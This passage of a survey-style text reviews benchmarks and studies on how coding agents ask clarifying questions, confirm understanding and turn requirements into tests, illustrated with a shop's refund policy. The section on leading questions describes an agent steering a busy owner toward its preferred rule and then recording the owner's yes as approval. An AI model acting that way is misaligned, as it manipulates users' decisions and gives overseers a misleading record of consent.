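The puzzles in ClarifyCodeBench come without a repository, so an agent has nowhere to look before it asks. Ambig-SWE, the benchmark from Vijayvargiya mentioned earlier, uses 500 real GitHub issues and their repositories. GPT-4o shortened each issue and removed details such as error messages. It also acted as a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a hidden full specification, in this case the original issue. When the original issue did not contain the answer, GPT-4o replied that it did not have that information.

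The experiments measured three abilities separately, on models released in 2024 and 2025. To test whether agents could detect missing information, Vijayvargiya gave them full and shortened issues at random, with prompts that encouraged questions to varying degrees. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, making the right choice 89% of the time under the strongest encouragement. It asked needlessly on 3% of the full issues and failed to ask on 18% of the shortened ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 95% of the full issues when told to check carefully that it had all the information. These figures count only questions asked in the first three turns, so they exclude cases where an agent discovers a gap later.

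The study measured the quality of the questions by comparing the information agents had before and after asking. Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Qwen needed an average of 6.02 questions and Claude 4.03. Claude explored the code first and asked only for what it could not find there. Qwen and DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, and some of their questions were about things they could have found in the repository. Some of DeepSeek's questions about implementation wasted a turn because the user didn't know the answers.

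The researchers made asking compulsory to see how well agents used the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Agents did not always act on the answers they received. For example, Qwen sometimes searched the repository for the file to change even after the user had named it.

Detecting a gap and writing code seem to be different skills, so Edwards and Schuster assigned them to different agents. One agent edits the repository, and a second watches its progress for signs of missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair resolved 69.4% of shortened issues of the same kind, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article on the paper's June revision, reports that agents that could not ask resolved 54.8% and agents with the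 full issues resolved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the performance lost by shortening the issues.

The same article suggests timing as a possible reason. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach, whereas the pair asked most of theirs early or midway. On the ClarifyCodeBench puzzles, the second agent raised the average F1 score by only two points over a plain prompt, perhaps because a short puzzle gives it little progress to watch.

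### Question quality, efficiency and knowing when to get help

Benchmarks for clarifying questions reward different things, and the same model can do well on one and poorly on another. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) mainly measures how well and how efficiently agents ask questions. It uses three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems, one without the goal, one without technical conditions and one with a precise term replaced by a loose one. One of its metrics, key question coverage, is the share of the user's key intentions that an agent's questions address. Another, average turns to clarify, is the average turn in which the agent recovers a missing condition, excluding conditions it never recovers.

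GPT5-Coder had the highest coverage in its first reply, at 0.867, and recovered missing conditions after 1.49 turns on average, compared with 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers attributed the difference to planning. GPT5-Coder tended to ask all its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type in the first turn and not ask about the sort order until the third.

*ClarifyCodeBench* has its own measure of efficiency, which gives full credit for a key question in the first turn, 0.63 for one in the second and 0.5 for one in the third. It divides the total by the best possible total for the same number of turns. An agent that asks one key question and then stops can therefore get a perfect score while missing two others, so the benchmark also scores how close the number of rounds comes to the ideal. The best of the six models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.30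 out of 1 on the first measure and 0.50 on the second. When a puzzle lacked two details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed very differently in the two experiments. In ClarEval, its first replies covered 85% of the key intentions. In ClarifyCodeBench, it asked an average of 0.29 questions per puzzle, when about 1.65 were needed. ClarEval's prompt encouraged questions, and all its problems were vague, with some missing the goal entirely. In ClarifyCodeBench, the model had to notice a small gap in a description that looked complete, and it could write the code straight away instead of asking. Models of that generation could write a good question when something led them to ask, but they often failed to notice that they needed to.

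*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. The researchers put three to five *blockers* in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks. A blocker is a piece of essential information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and that the agent can neither find nor guess. In one query task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told what "quick" means. Agents usually discover these gaps only as they work. When the researchers took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

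The benchmark counts how many tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, and it scores the agent's questions with an F1 measure like CONTRA's. When the four models in the original test had all the information up front, they solved 86% to 91% of the query tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best model solved 39% of the query tasks and 9% of the software tasks.

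### Whether good coders ask good questions

In ClarifyCodeBench, GPT-5 solved the most puzzles from complete descriptions (52.5%) but scored 0.21 for its questions, behind DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved 50.0% and scored 0.30. Qwen3-235B solved 47.5% but scored only 0.07. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer before replying made it ask slightly fewer questions.

Models from late 2026 are much better at asking, but the mismatch remains. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. GPT-5.3 Codex, one of the models in the original paper, scored 4.3%. The scores appear to count tasks solved within three attempts.

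Claude Opus 5 solves 57.0% of the tasks in HiL-Bench and 99.4% in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark that Scale Labs also runs, where the task descriptions are complete. Gemini 4 Argon scores 62.0% and 99.2%. Some of the coding results come from different agent software, so the comparisons are not exact. Coding and asking skills have improved together across model generations, but coding skill is a poor guide to asking skill within a generation, because coding scores this close to the maximum can hardly predict asking scores that range from about 35% to 80% among current models.

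Part of the rise may come from training for this kind of task. Elfeki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real blocker and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a reward at the end of each task for the share of blockers it had found. The model asked better questions on new tasks and solved more of them. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions on software tasks, which suggests it had learned something general about noticing gaps. However, 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained later models on similar material or on the tasks themselves.

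Instructions can change behaviour as much as training does. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. With its default instructions, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks. When the researchers told it that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. With the same wording, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 12%. It responded more to a rule that hints in the code did not count as answers, because it had been using such hints as a reason not to ask.

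### Too few questions and too many

Asking too few questions increases the expected rework without the user knowing, while asking too many visibly takes up the user's time. At five minutes each, fifty questions would take the shop's owner more than four hours and save at most an hour of rework. HiL-Bench's scoring penalizes unnecessary questions. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an F1 score of only 14.5%.

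Encouraging an agent more strongly to ask questions can move it from asking too few to asking too many. In the Ambig-SWE tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask questions on 81% of the shortened issues under a neutral prompt and only 10% under the strongest one, but its rate of needless questions on full issues rose from 0% to 36%. The rule that made Claude Code ask more could also lead to needless questions in ordinary work, where the code often contains the answer. HiL-Bench cannot fully measure this effect because every one of its tasks contains gaps that only a person can fill.

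Extra questions also help little once an agent has asked the important ones. The blog article on *Ask or Assume?* reports that the two-agent system asked about 68.8% of the issues when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging 3.06 questions on each. With Kimi K2.6, it asked about 87% and averaged 8.71 questions. Both versions resolved 69.4% of the issues.

Putting several questions in one message can reduce the burden of each, since much of that burden is the interruption. The owner could decide at once whether refunds go to the card and whether they include the delivery charge. But some questions depend on earlier answers. If the owner says that customers cannot cancel after dispatch, the agent doesn't need to ask how many days after dispatch they have. CONTRA benefits from asking one question at a time for this reason, so it makes sense to ask independent questions together and hold back the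 dependent ones.

The user also has to be able to answer. A shop owner can say whether a customer should get a refund for a mug that arrived last week, but probably not whether the refund function should be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The owner could immediately answer "If a customer clicks the button twice, should they get one refund or two?", although the agent should be able to work that out without asking. If the owner hasn't decided on a requirement, even a clear question takes longer to answer because they have to decide first. That raises k, but nobody can infer a decision the owner hasn't made.

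### Leading questions

A question can also steer the user towards the answer the agent prefers. For example, an agent might say, "I'll let customers cancel until the parcel is dispatched, which is standard. Is that OK?" A busy owner may agree because the proposal sounds reasonable, or because they trust the agent to know what is standard.

An owner may agree to a proposed rule even when they want a different one, which makes the question less valuable. Suppose an owner who wants one of the other two rules would agree to this proposal half the time. After a yes, the probability that the agent is building the wrong rule is still about 0.18. The question avoids an expected 6 minutes of rework, compared with 12 for a neutral question about dispatch. The agent is also likely to treat the yes as settling the matter, and the session log will record that the owner approved the rule.

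Closed questions carry some of this risk even when the agent words them neutrally. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because it can then calculate the value of every possible answer. But the agent writes the options, and the right one may not be among them. The shop's owner might want to give customers 14 days for ordinary stock and no right to cancel custom goods, but none of the three readings allows this. A question about a specific case lets the owner give an answer the agent did not list: "A customer received a mug with her name on it five days ago and wants her money back. What should happen?" TiCoder, which shows users generated tests, also relies on concrete cases.

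Coding agents seldom show users the alternatives on their own. Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA as a plug-in for Claude Code and examined how the agent reported its decisions after 40 small changes to Python projects. The share of reported decisions that mentioned another way to read the request was 7.1% without the plug-in and 47.8% with it. The agent gave these reports after the work rather than asking questions before it, but a user who sees only one option has the same difficulty in both cases.

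A real owner might say yes to a leading question whichever answer it suggests, but ClarifyCodeBench and HiL-Bench cannot detect this problem. In both, a language model compares the agent's question with a list and returns the stored answer if the subject matches, so a leading question gets the same reply as a neutral one.

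## Confirming that the agent has understood

Suppose the shop's owner has now told the agent that customers can cancel for two weeks after they get their order, "but not the personalised stuff." The agent could still build the wrong program. It might count the two weeks from dispatch because that is the only date the shop's code records. It might also refuse to cancel a custom mug that nobody has printed yet, which the owner would allow.

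An agent has understood a user's answer if it can work out what the program should do in the cases the user cares about, including cases the answer didn't mention. To confirm this, the agent has to show its understanding in a form the user can correct, preferably before it writes much code.

### Restatements, specifications, plans and prototypes

The quickest method is for the agent to restate the requirement along with its consequences, since repeating the owner's words would show only that the agent received them. For example, the agent might write: "A customer who got a plain mug on 1 March can cancel until 15 March. A customer who ordered a mug with a name on it can't cancel, even if nobody has printed it yet." The owner can see at once that the second sentence is too strict. Acceptance tests can serve the same purpose in runnable form.

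A restatement usually covers one answer, whereas a written specification puts all the rules together, so a reader can compare them. The owner might notice that one rule requires refunds to go to the original card while another requires the payment record to be deleted as soon as the parcel arrives. The document also outlasts the session, so the next agent can read it. However, its length makes it harder to check, because a reader can easily miss one wrong line among fifty.

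A plan describes how the agent intends to make the change, including which files it will edit, in what order, and which tests it will run. A developer reading the plan might notice that the agent intends to delete cancelled orders from the database, which would upset the accountant. The owner probably wouldn't notice that, but a developer who doesn't know the shop's policy could approve a sound plan that implements the wrong cancellation rule.

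Prototypes are the best of these for undecided requirements. An owner who has never thought about partial cancellation may think of it when they see a single "cancel" button beside an order for three items. But a prototype mostly shows what is on the screen, so clicking through it won't reveal whether the money reaches the right card or whether one customer can open another's order.

### Who corrects and who accepts

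In a company, several people may share the checking. Anthropic, the vendor of Claude, recommends one procedure in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (August 2026; SDLC stands for software development lifecycle). Claude writes three documents before it writes any code, and each becomes the input for the next.

| File | Contents | Who corrects it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| intent.md | The problem, the proposed outcome, who and what it affects, constraints and open questions | The person with the idea, then the product owner | The product owner |
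| spec.md | Requirements and design, with areas of concern flagged | The product owner, who settles each concern with whoever owns the relevant policy | The product owner, who consults a technical lead on higher-risk work |
| plan.md | Files to change, order of work, risks and the tests that will prove the result | The engineer | The engineer, or a tech lead or architect for higher-risk work |

In the playbook's insurance example, customers keep phoning to ask where their claim is, so an employee in claims operations proposes showing the status online. The intent file forbids new personal data in the session and leaves open whether outside loss adjusters need access too. When the product owner reviews the specification, they check that it either answers this question or keeps it marked as open, so that the agent doesn't settle it by guessing.

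The engineer has Claude plan in a mode where it can read the code but cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. Anthropic advises revising the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement the change from it. This standard is demanding but useful, because it exposes anything Claude and the engineer settled in conversation but never wrote down. Once the plan is accepted, Claude can make its edits without asking about each one, so a mistake left in the plan may go unnoticed until code review.

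The person who had the idea corrects only the first file. The product owner then judges whether the specification solves the stated problem, and the engineer judges the plan. If the product owner misreads the intent, only the person who had the idea would know, and they may not see the result until the software is built. This matters less in the shop, because its owner is both the person with the idea and the product owner.

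The playbook proposes measures for each file, most of which a company can read from its version history:

- For the intent, the time from the first conversation to a committed file, the share of intents that the product owner accepts, and the number of changes to the file after the first version of the specification.
- For the specification, the time between the intent and the specification, and the number of changes to the specification after the first version of the plan.
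- For the plan, the share of changes that merge from the first attempt, the time from approval to merging, the number of rework cycles, and how often the merged code still matches the plan.

Anthropic expects the first of these times to fall from weeks to hours, but the playbook reports no results for any of the measures. The counts of late changes are the best evidence of understanding, though they are ambiguous. A specification may go unedited because it is right or because nobody reread it, and a late edit may correct a misunderstanding or record a change of mind. The measures of speed are weaker evidence because they improve when people approve documents without reading them.

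Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source toolkit, follows a similar sequence with any coding agent. GitHub describes four phases (specification, plan, tasks and implementation), each producing a Markdown file for the next. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes the full specification. The user then gives the technical direction, and the agent writes the plan and breaks it into tasks. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* also lists a command that looks for gaps in the specification, asks the user about them and adds the answers to the document. The user can then see how the agent recorded each answer.

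The playbook mainly covers who accepts which file, while Spec Kit is built around commands and adds a task list between the plan and the code. Each extra document gives people another chance to notice a misunderstanding, but the agent can also introduce one while writing it. For example, "fourteen days after delivery" in the specification could become "fourteen days after dispatch" in the task list. Spec Kit includes an analysis that compares its documents and could catch that change, but not a rule that is wrong in all of them.

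### Scoring a specification

A specification can be clear, complete and consistent but describe what a different user would want, not the one who requested the software. *Turning Intent into Specifications* (Wang, Han and colleagues) therefore scores agents in two ways. Its benchmark, SpecBench, has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users who differ in experience, priorities and patience. One simulated user runs a small yoga studio, keeps bookings in a shared spreadsheet, and pictures Excel when she hears the word "database."

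The first score measures how well the agent predicts a user's choices. Each simulated user answers 80 multiple-choice design questions about a project. The agent sees the questions, the user's request and a summary of earlier conversations. It can ask up to five or ten questions, depending on the run, and then predicts all 80 answers. The score excludes questions on which the user has no preference.

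Asking questions usually helped. Claude Code predicted better with ten questions than with none in 80% of cases, and Google's Gemini CLI did in 61%. Agents were told to stop early only if they were confident of every answer. Gemini CLI stopped early in 17% of runs, but its confidence was often misplaced.

For the second score, the agent writes a nine-section specification without seeing the 80 questions. Three language models, each playing the user, rate it from 1 to 5 for coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability. Claude Code averaged 4.24, Cursor CLI 4.19 and Gemini CLI 3.52. Consistency and readability hardly depend on who the user is, so a well-written document can get a good part of this score without fitting the user.

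The researchers' own agent, Buddy, scored 4.28 and asked fewer questions. Buddy simulates the user three times, with the full user profile, with a fifth of it missing and with no profile. If all three simulations confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it without asking. This saves the user time, but the agreement confirms only that the simulations made the same guess. Claude Opus 4.6 ran both Buddy and Claude Code, simulated a third of the "real" users and was one of the judges, so Buddy's guesses may match these users better than they would match real people.

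### Understanding and delivery on freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding separately from the finished software. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers, and picked out the requirements that mattered for delivery. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent with each other. The researchers replaced client accounts and live services with local substitutes so that agents could work offline.

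A run has three parts:

1. The coding agent reads an incomplete request and the supplied files, then questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. A second model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent decides when to stop asking and cannot write the software until then.
2. One copy of the agent builds the software from what it has learned, with no further access to the client. A task counts as delivered only if the software passes every acceptance test.
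3. Another copy, starting from the same information, answers questions about what the software should do. There are 512 of these across the benchmark, about five per task. A correct answer earns 1, a partial one 0.5, and a wrong or empty one 0.

The two copies never exchange information. If the agent that builds the software saw a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?", it would learn that the client cares about the distinction and might write different code.

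GPT-6 Astra delivered 67% of the tasks and scored 87.5% on the questions, the best result on both. Claude Opus 5 delivered 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 delivered 60%. With 100 tasks, these results are too close to Astra's to rank the three models confidently. The weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, delivered 39%. Models that scored higher on the questions tended to deliver more tasks (correlation 0.89).

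For two of the cheaper models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could learn about the requirements.

| Model | Measure | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks delivered | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Score on questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Tasks delivered | 5% | 39% | 71% |
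| GLM-5.3 Flash | Score on questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Talking to the client therefore made up for somewhat more than half of the loss caused by the missing requirements. Part of the gain probably comes from technical details. The tests can run only if the software accepts the agreed inputs and returns the agreed outputs, and the agent may have to get these from the client. A test would fail over a differently named field that a human client might accept.

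The delivery figures also depend on the rule that a task counts as delivered only if every test passes. With questions before coding, Luna met 82.7% of the individual requirements but delivered only 49% of the tasks. If a task had five requirements, each with an independent 82.7% chance of being met, all five would be met about 39% of the time. Luna's 49% is higher, so its failures were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

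The agents' main problem was failing to obtain information. When they stopped asking questions, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request and files, depending on the model and excluding unusually short or long conversations. The agents seldom misunderstood what the client had fully explained. Across the nine models, they answered 2.8% to 6.4% of the questions about fully disclosed requirements incorrectly, and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partially. Asking better questions would probably help these agents more than understanding the answers better. But misunderstandings are harder for a client to catch, because the client has already given the right answer and has no reason to repeat it.

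### From a correct answer to correct code

An agent can also explain a requirement correctly and then fail to implement it, and asking it to restate the requirement would not reveal the failure. In SWE-Clar, this happened with 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna said that the program should report an error for malformed historical data and return empty results for a valid but empty history. But its code first converted any input into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of reporting an error.

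An agent can also explain a requirement wrongly and still code it correctly. In another task, Luna's answer about a search filter left out what should happen when nothing matches, but its program handled that case properly. When agents explained a requirement wrongly, the code passed its tests 33.9% to 68.4% of the time, compared with 86.3% to 91.3% when they explained it correctly. A wrong explanation is therefore a good reason to stop an agent before it codes, but code still fails roughly one time in ten after a correct explanation.

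In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between learning requirements and carrying them out. They wrote a detailed specification for each of 480 open-source projects, then cut it down to a short, vague request. The agent had to build the whole project from scratch and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, which the user answered only from stored records of the missing details. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden constraints and passed 37.2% of the test cases. Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6% and passed 38.2%, the highest pass rate.

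Several experiments on the 50 smallest projects suggest why. In one, the researchers attached every stored answer to the vague request, so the agents had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification, which held the same information in an organised form. The researchers also varied the limit on questions for one model, GLM-5.1. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 increased its pass rate from 22.9% to 37.4%, but at 24 the rate fell to 34.4%, even though the model had gathered more information.

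Runnable example cases helped GLM-5.1 most, raising its pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%, although the agent uncovered slightly fewer constraints than before. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, but it would then have had to piece them together from replies and build its own way of running them. Some of the examples were also scored cases, which inflates the gain, but Peng and colleagues report improvement on separately written cases too.

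These results suggest that one organised specification would work better for the shop than a long chat log, even when both contain the same answers. They also suggest that the owner's decision about the unprinted mug should be in a form the agent can run.

### Requirements that arrive during the work

Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models keep questioning the client while they coded. The share of tasks delivered fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Their answers about the requirements also got worse. The researchers suggest that the agents confused the current requirements with earlier assumptions they had since corrected. An agent that can ask later may also put off important questions until it has already built on a guess.

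This supports settling as much as possible before coding, but it doesn't show that everything can be settled by then. In the original Upwork conversations that revealed further requirements after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the recorded period, and the rest came out later.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) studwas how agents handle requirements that come out gradually. It converts 75 tasks from existing coding benchmarks into conversations with a simulated senior developer, who starts with a vague request, comments on the agent's plan, inspects its code and adds requirements a few at a time. With full instructions at the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. When the simulated developer revealed the same requirements gradually, the models solved 26.7% and 24.7%.

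From a brief request and the repository, some models wrote plans that covered more than 80% of the task's goals. Coverage usually fell in the first version of the code, partly because the scoring model graded plans more leniently. It recovered as the user gave feedback, and three of the five models ended up addressing more than 90% of the goals on average. Those three still solved only about 19% to 27% of the tasks, because code can address a goal without meeting it. For the same reason, a plan that a person approves can cover most of the goals and still lead to code that doesn't meet them.

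The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. The two most common were technical bugs and the agent forgetting requirements the user had given earlier, each with about a third of the labels. Misinterpretation and bad assumptions made up about 14%. An approved specification can also go out of date, so Li and colleagues advise agents to update their record of the requirements, their plan and the related checks whenever a later answer changes an assumption.

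*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correction an agent needs. The study rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions, each with a simulated user based on the original one. The simulated user speaks up only when the agent's work calls for it, for example by repeating the original user's complaint if the new agent makes the same mistake. An explicit correction counts as 1, and a hint that something may be wrong counts as 0.2.

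Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections. MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across all seven models, those that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections. Even the best agent needed more than one correction per task on average, so a user who approves the specification and then stops watching would miss the chance to correct it.

### What simulated users leave out

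Simulated users make these experiments repeatable, but they are easier to work with than most people.

Simulated users rarely change their minds. When Upwork clients changed a requirement, Li and colleagues kept only the final version, so the simulated client wanted the same thing throughout. In SWE-Interact, the requests that the simulated developer seems to add all come from a full specification written in advance. SWE-Together comes closer to real changes of mind, because some of its users' later requests were new when the original person made them, but a different agent's work might have given that person different ideas.

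Simulated clients also know too much to be realistic. The client in SWE-Clar can state the exact format of an error message, which few shop owners could do. A model also checks its replies, which nobody does for a human client. This model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and nearly half of those changed from wrong to right. SpecBench is more realistic in this respect because its users may have no preference or may not understand a question. One user, when asked about automated deployment, replied, "I don't think I use any of those things."

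Simulated users also show little impatience. Wang and colleagues limit their least engaged users to very short replies, but the client in SWE-Clar will answer any number of questions. In one of the longest SWE-Interact sessions, the simulated developer sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the agent's work. A busy person would probably have accepted the result or given up much sooner.

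The choice of model to simulate the user also changes the results. In ICAE-Bench, GLM-5.1 passed 27.4% of the test cases with one model as the user and 40.7% with another, although both simulated users answered from the same records. In SWE-Interact, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks with one simulated user and 30.7% with another. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between coding agents that the benchmarks are meant to measure.

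Two comparisons with real people, both outside programming, found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from *τ*-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Testing with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

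For coding, the evidence is more favourable, but there is less of it. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. Basing each simulated user on a particular person's session probably helps. But a simulated user can sound like a person and still be more thorough or patient than one, and the four people judging the sessions could not see what the original person would have done with the new agent's work.

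*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded coding sessions with new agents, using a model of what the user wanted and what would have satisfied them. When 16 users replayed their own sessions, 14 changed how they ranked the agents. Experience with one's own requests evidently matters when judging an agent, but the study did not test whether restatements or specifications prevent misunderstandings. For realism, *SWE-Journey* (2026) instead draws four types of user from real interactions and gives them longer tasks.

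### Approving a document without reading it

A language model that plays the user reads every line of a specification before rating it, but a shop owner may skim the first page and type "looks good." That approval is almost no evidence that the agent understood what the owner wants.

How much an approval is worth depends on how likely the user is to notice a mistake. Suppose the agent never asked about the cancellation rule and simply wrote its best guess, cancellation before dispatch only, into the specification. Let p be the probability that this rule is wrong and r the probability that the owner would notice if it were. If the owner always approves a rule that is right, the probability that an approved rule is wrong is

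p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The agent earlier estimated p at 0.3. If the owner doesn't read the document, r is 0 and the probability stays at 0.3. If the rule is on page six and the owner has a 20% chance of noticing it, approval lowers the probability only to about 0.26. If the rule is one of four lines in a short message and the owner has a 90% chance of noticing it, the probability falls to about 0.04.

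The length of the document therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic tells product owners to start with the concerns that Claude has flagged, which directs them to the points where it is unsure. This is less useful for catching rules that the agent got wrong but didn't flag. To help catch those, the agent could pick the few rules that would be hardest to change later and ask the owner to decide a specific case for each, such as whether a customer can cancel an order for a personalized mug an hour after placing it. The owner has to think about the case to answer, whereas they could approve a fifty-line document without reading it.

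## Turning requirements into tests and metrics

By now the shop's owner has settled several rules. Customers can cancel ordinary stock until 14 days after delivery and a custom mug until the workshop prints it. The refund goes back to the card they paid with. If the agent writes these rules in a form a computer can check, the agent can test its own work, and the owner can find out without reading any code whether the software follows them.

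### From single tests to special-purpose languages

Lahiri orders checkable specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they define, from a test of a single case to a description so complete that a compiler can generate the program from it.

| Kind of specification | Example for the shop | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output test | A plain mug that cost $20 and arrived five days ago gets a refund of $20 | The program handles this order correctly | Somebody has to think of each case and know the right answer |
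| Assertion or postcondition | No refund exceeds what the customer paid | The program detects every violation that occurs while it runs | A little computing time on each run, and no warning before the violation happens |
| Contract proved for all inputs | The same rule, proved before the program runs | No possible order can break the rule | Writing the contract and the extra statements that the proof needs |
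| Special-purpose language | The whole refund policy, in a language made for such policies | The generated code follows the policy | Building the language, which works for only one kind of problem |

An assertion is a statement in the code that must be true when the program reaches it. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. Unlike a test, it needs no expected answer for each input. For the earlier request to remove duplicates, if the user wants to drop every repeated number, two lines of Python are enough:

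```
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list, so the program that keeps one copy of the 2 violates it. The second requires the result to include all such numbers. Without the second line, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

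Language models can write postconditions from a description in ordinary language. According to Lahiri, these postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's runs, had missed some of the bugs they caught. Daikon can only describe what the program already does, whereas a model can work from a description of what it should do. Because the generated postconditions missed most of the bugs, they work better as an additional check than as a replacement for tests.

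A class invariant is a rule about a whole module's data that must hold between operations. For the shop, one invariant is that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. This rule covers double clicks and partial cancellations, even if nobody wrote a test for either. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of rules about separate functions, so a person can realistically review it.

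A proof covers every possible input, but it takes more work. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the developer writes preconditions (what must be true before a function runs), postconditions (what must be true when it finishes), and loop invariants (what must stay true each time a loop repeats). *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) calls writing the supporting annotations the main bottleneck. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the verifier may reject a correct program because it lacks a helpful annotation, and may accept a wrong program because the specification is too weak.

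Models are reducing the first difficulty. Lahiri cites VeriStruct, an AI system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for data structures such as linked lists and hash maps. The second difficulty would remain even with a perfect prover, because it concerns what the user wants.

Special-purpose languages suit problems that many people share and have already described precisely. In the 3DGen system, AI agents translate published descriptions of network formats into a language called 3D, and a compiler turns the result into a parser, a program that reads data in that format. The system has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. Inventing a language for one shop's refund policy would hardly be worth the effort. A dozen tests and a few postconditions would probably be enough, perhaps with a proof of the rule about total refunds.

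### How TiCoder uses tests to find out what the user wants

Tests can also help to discover a requirement. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, which shows the user generated tests and uses the answers to choose between programs. Like ClarifyGPT, it looks for inputs on which several programs disagree. It works as follows:

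1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. The system runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. It gives each test a score, min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures), and shows the user the test with the highest score.
5. The user answers that the program should pass the test, that it should fail, or that the case is undefined. In a second version of TiCoder, the user supplies the correct output instead.
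6. The system removes every program that contradicts the answer, then returns to step 4 until it runs out of tests or reaches a limit.
7. The user receives the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the approved tests, which can later catch changes that break the same behaviour.

The score is highest when a test splits the programs evenly, because either answer then removes half of them. Suppose a model writes ten programs for the shop before the owner has explained the policy. Six allow cancellation only before dispatch, three also allow it for 14 days after delivery, and one allows it for any order except custom goods.

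| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain mug, not yet dispatched, gets a refund | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A plain mug, delivered 5 days ago, gets a refund | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| A plain mug, delivered 40 days ago, gets a refund | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| A custom mug, printed but not dispatched, gets a refund | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

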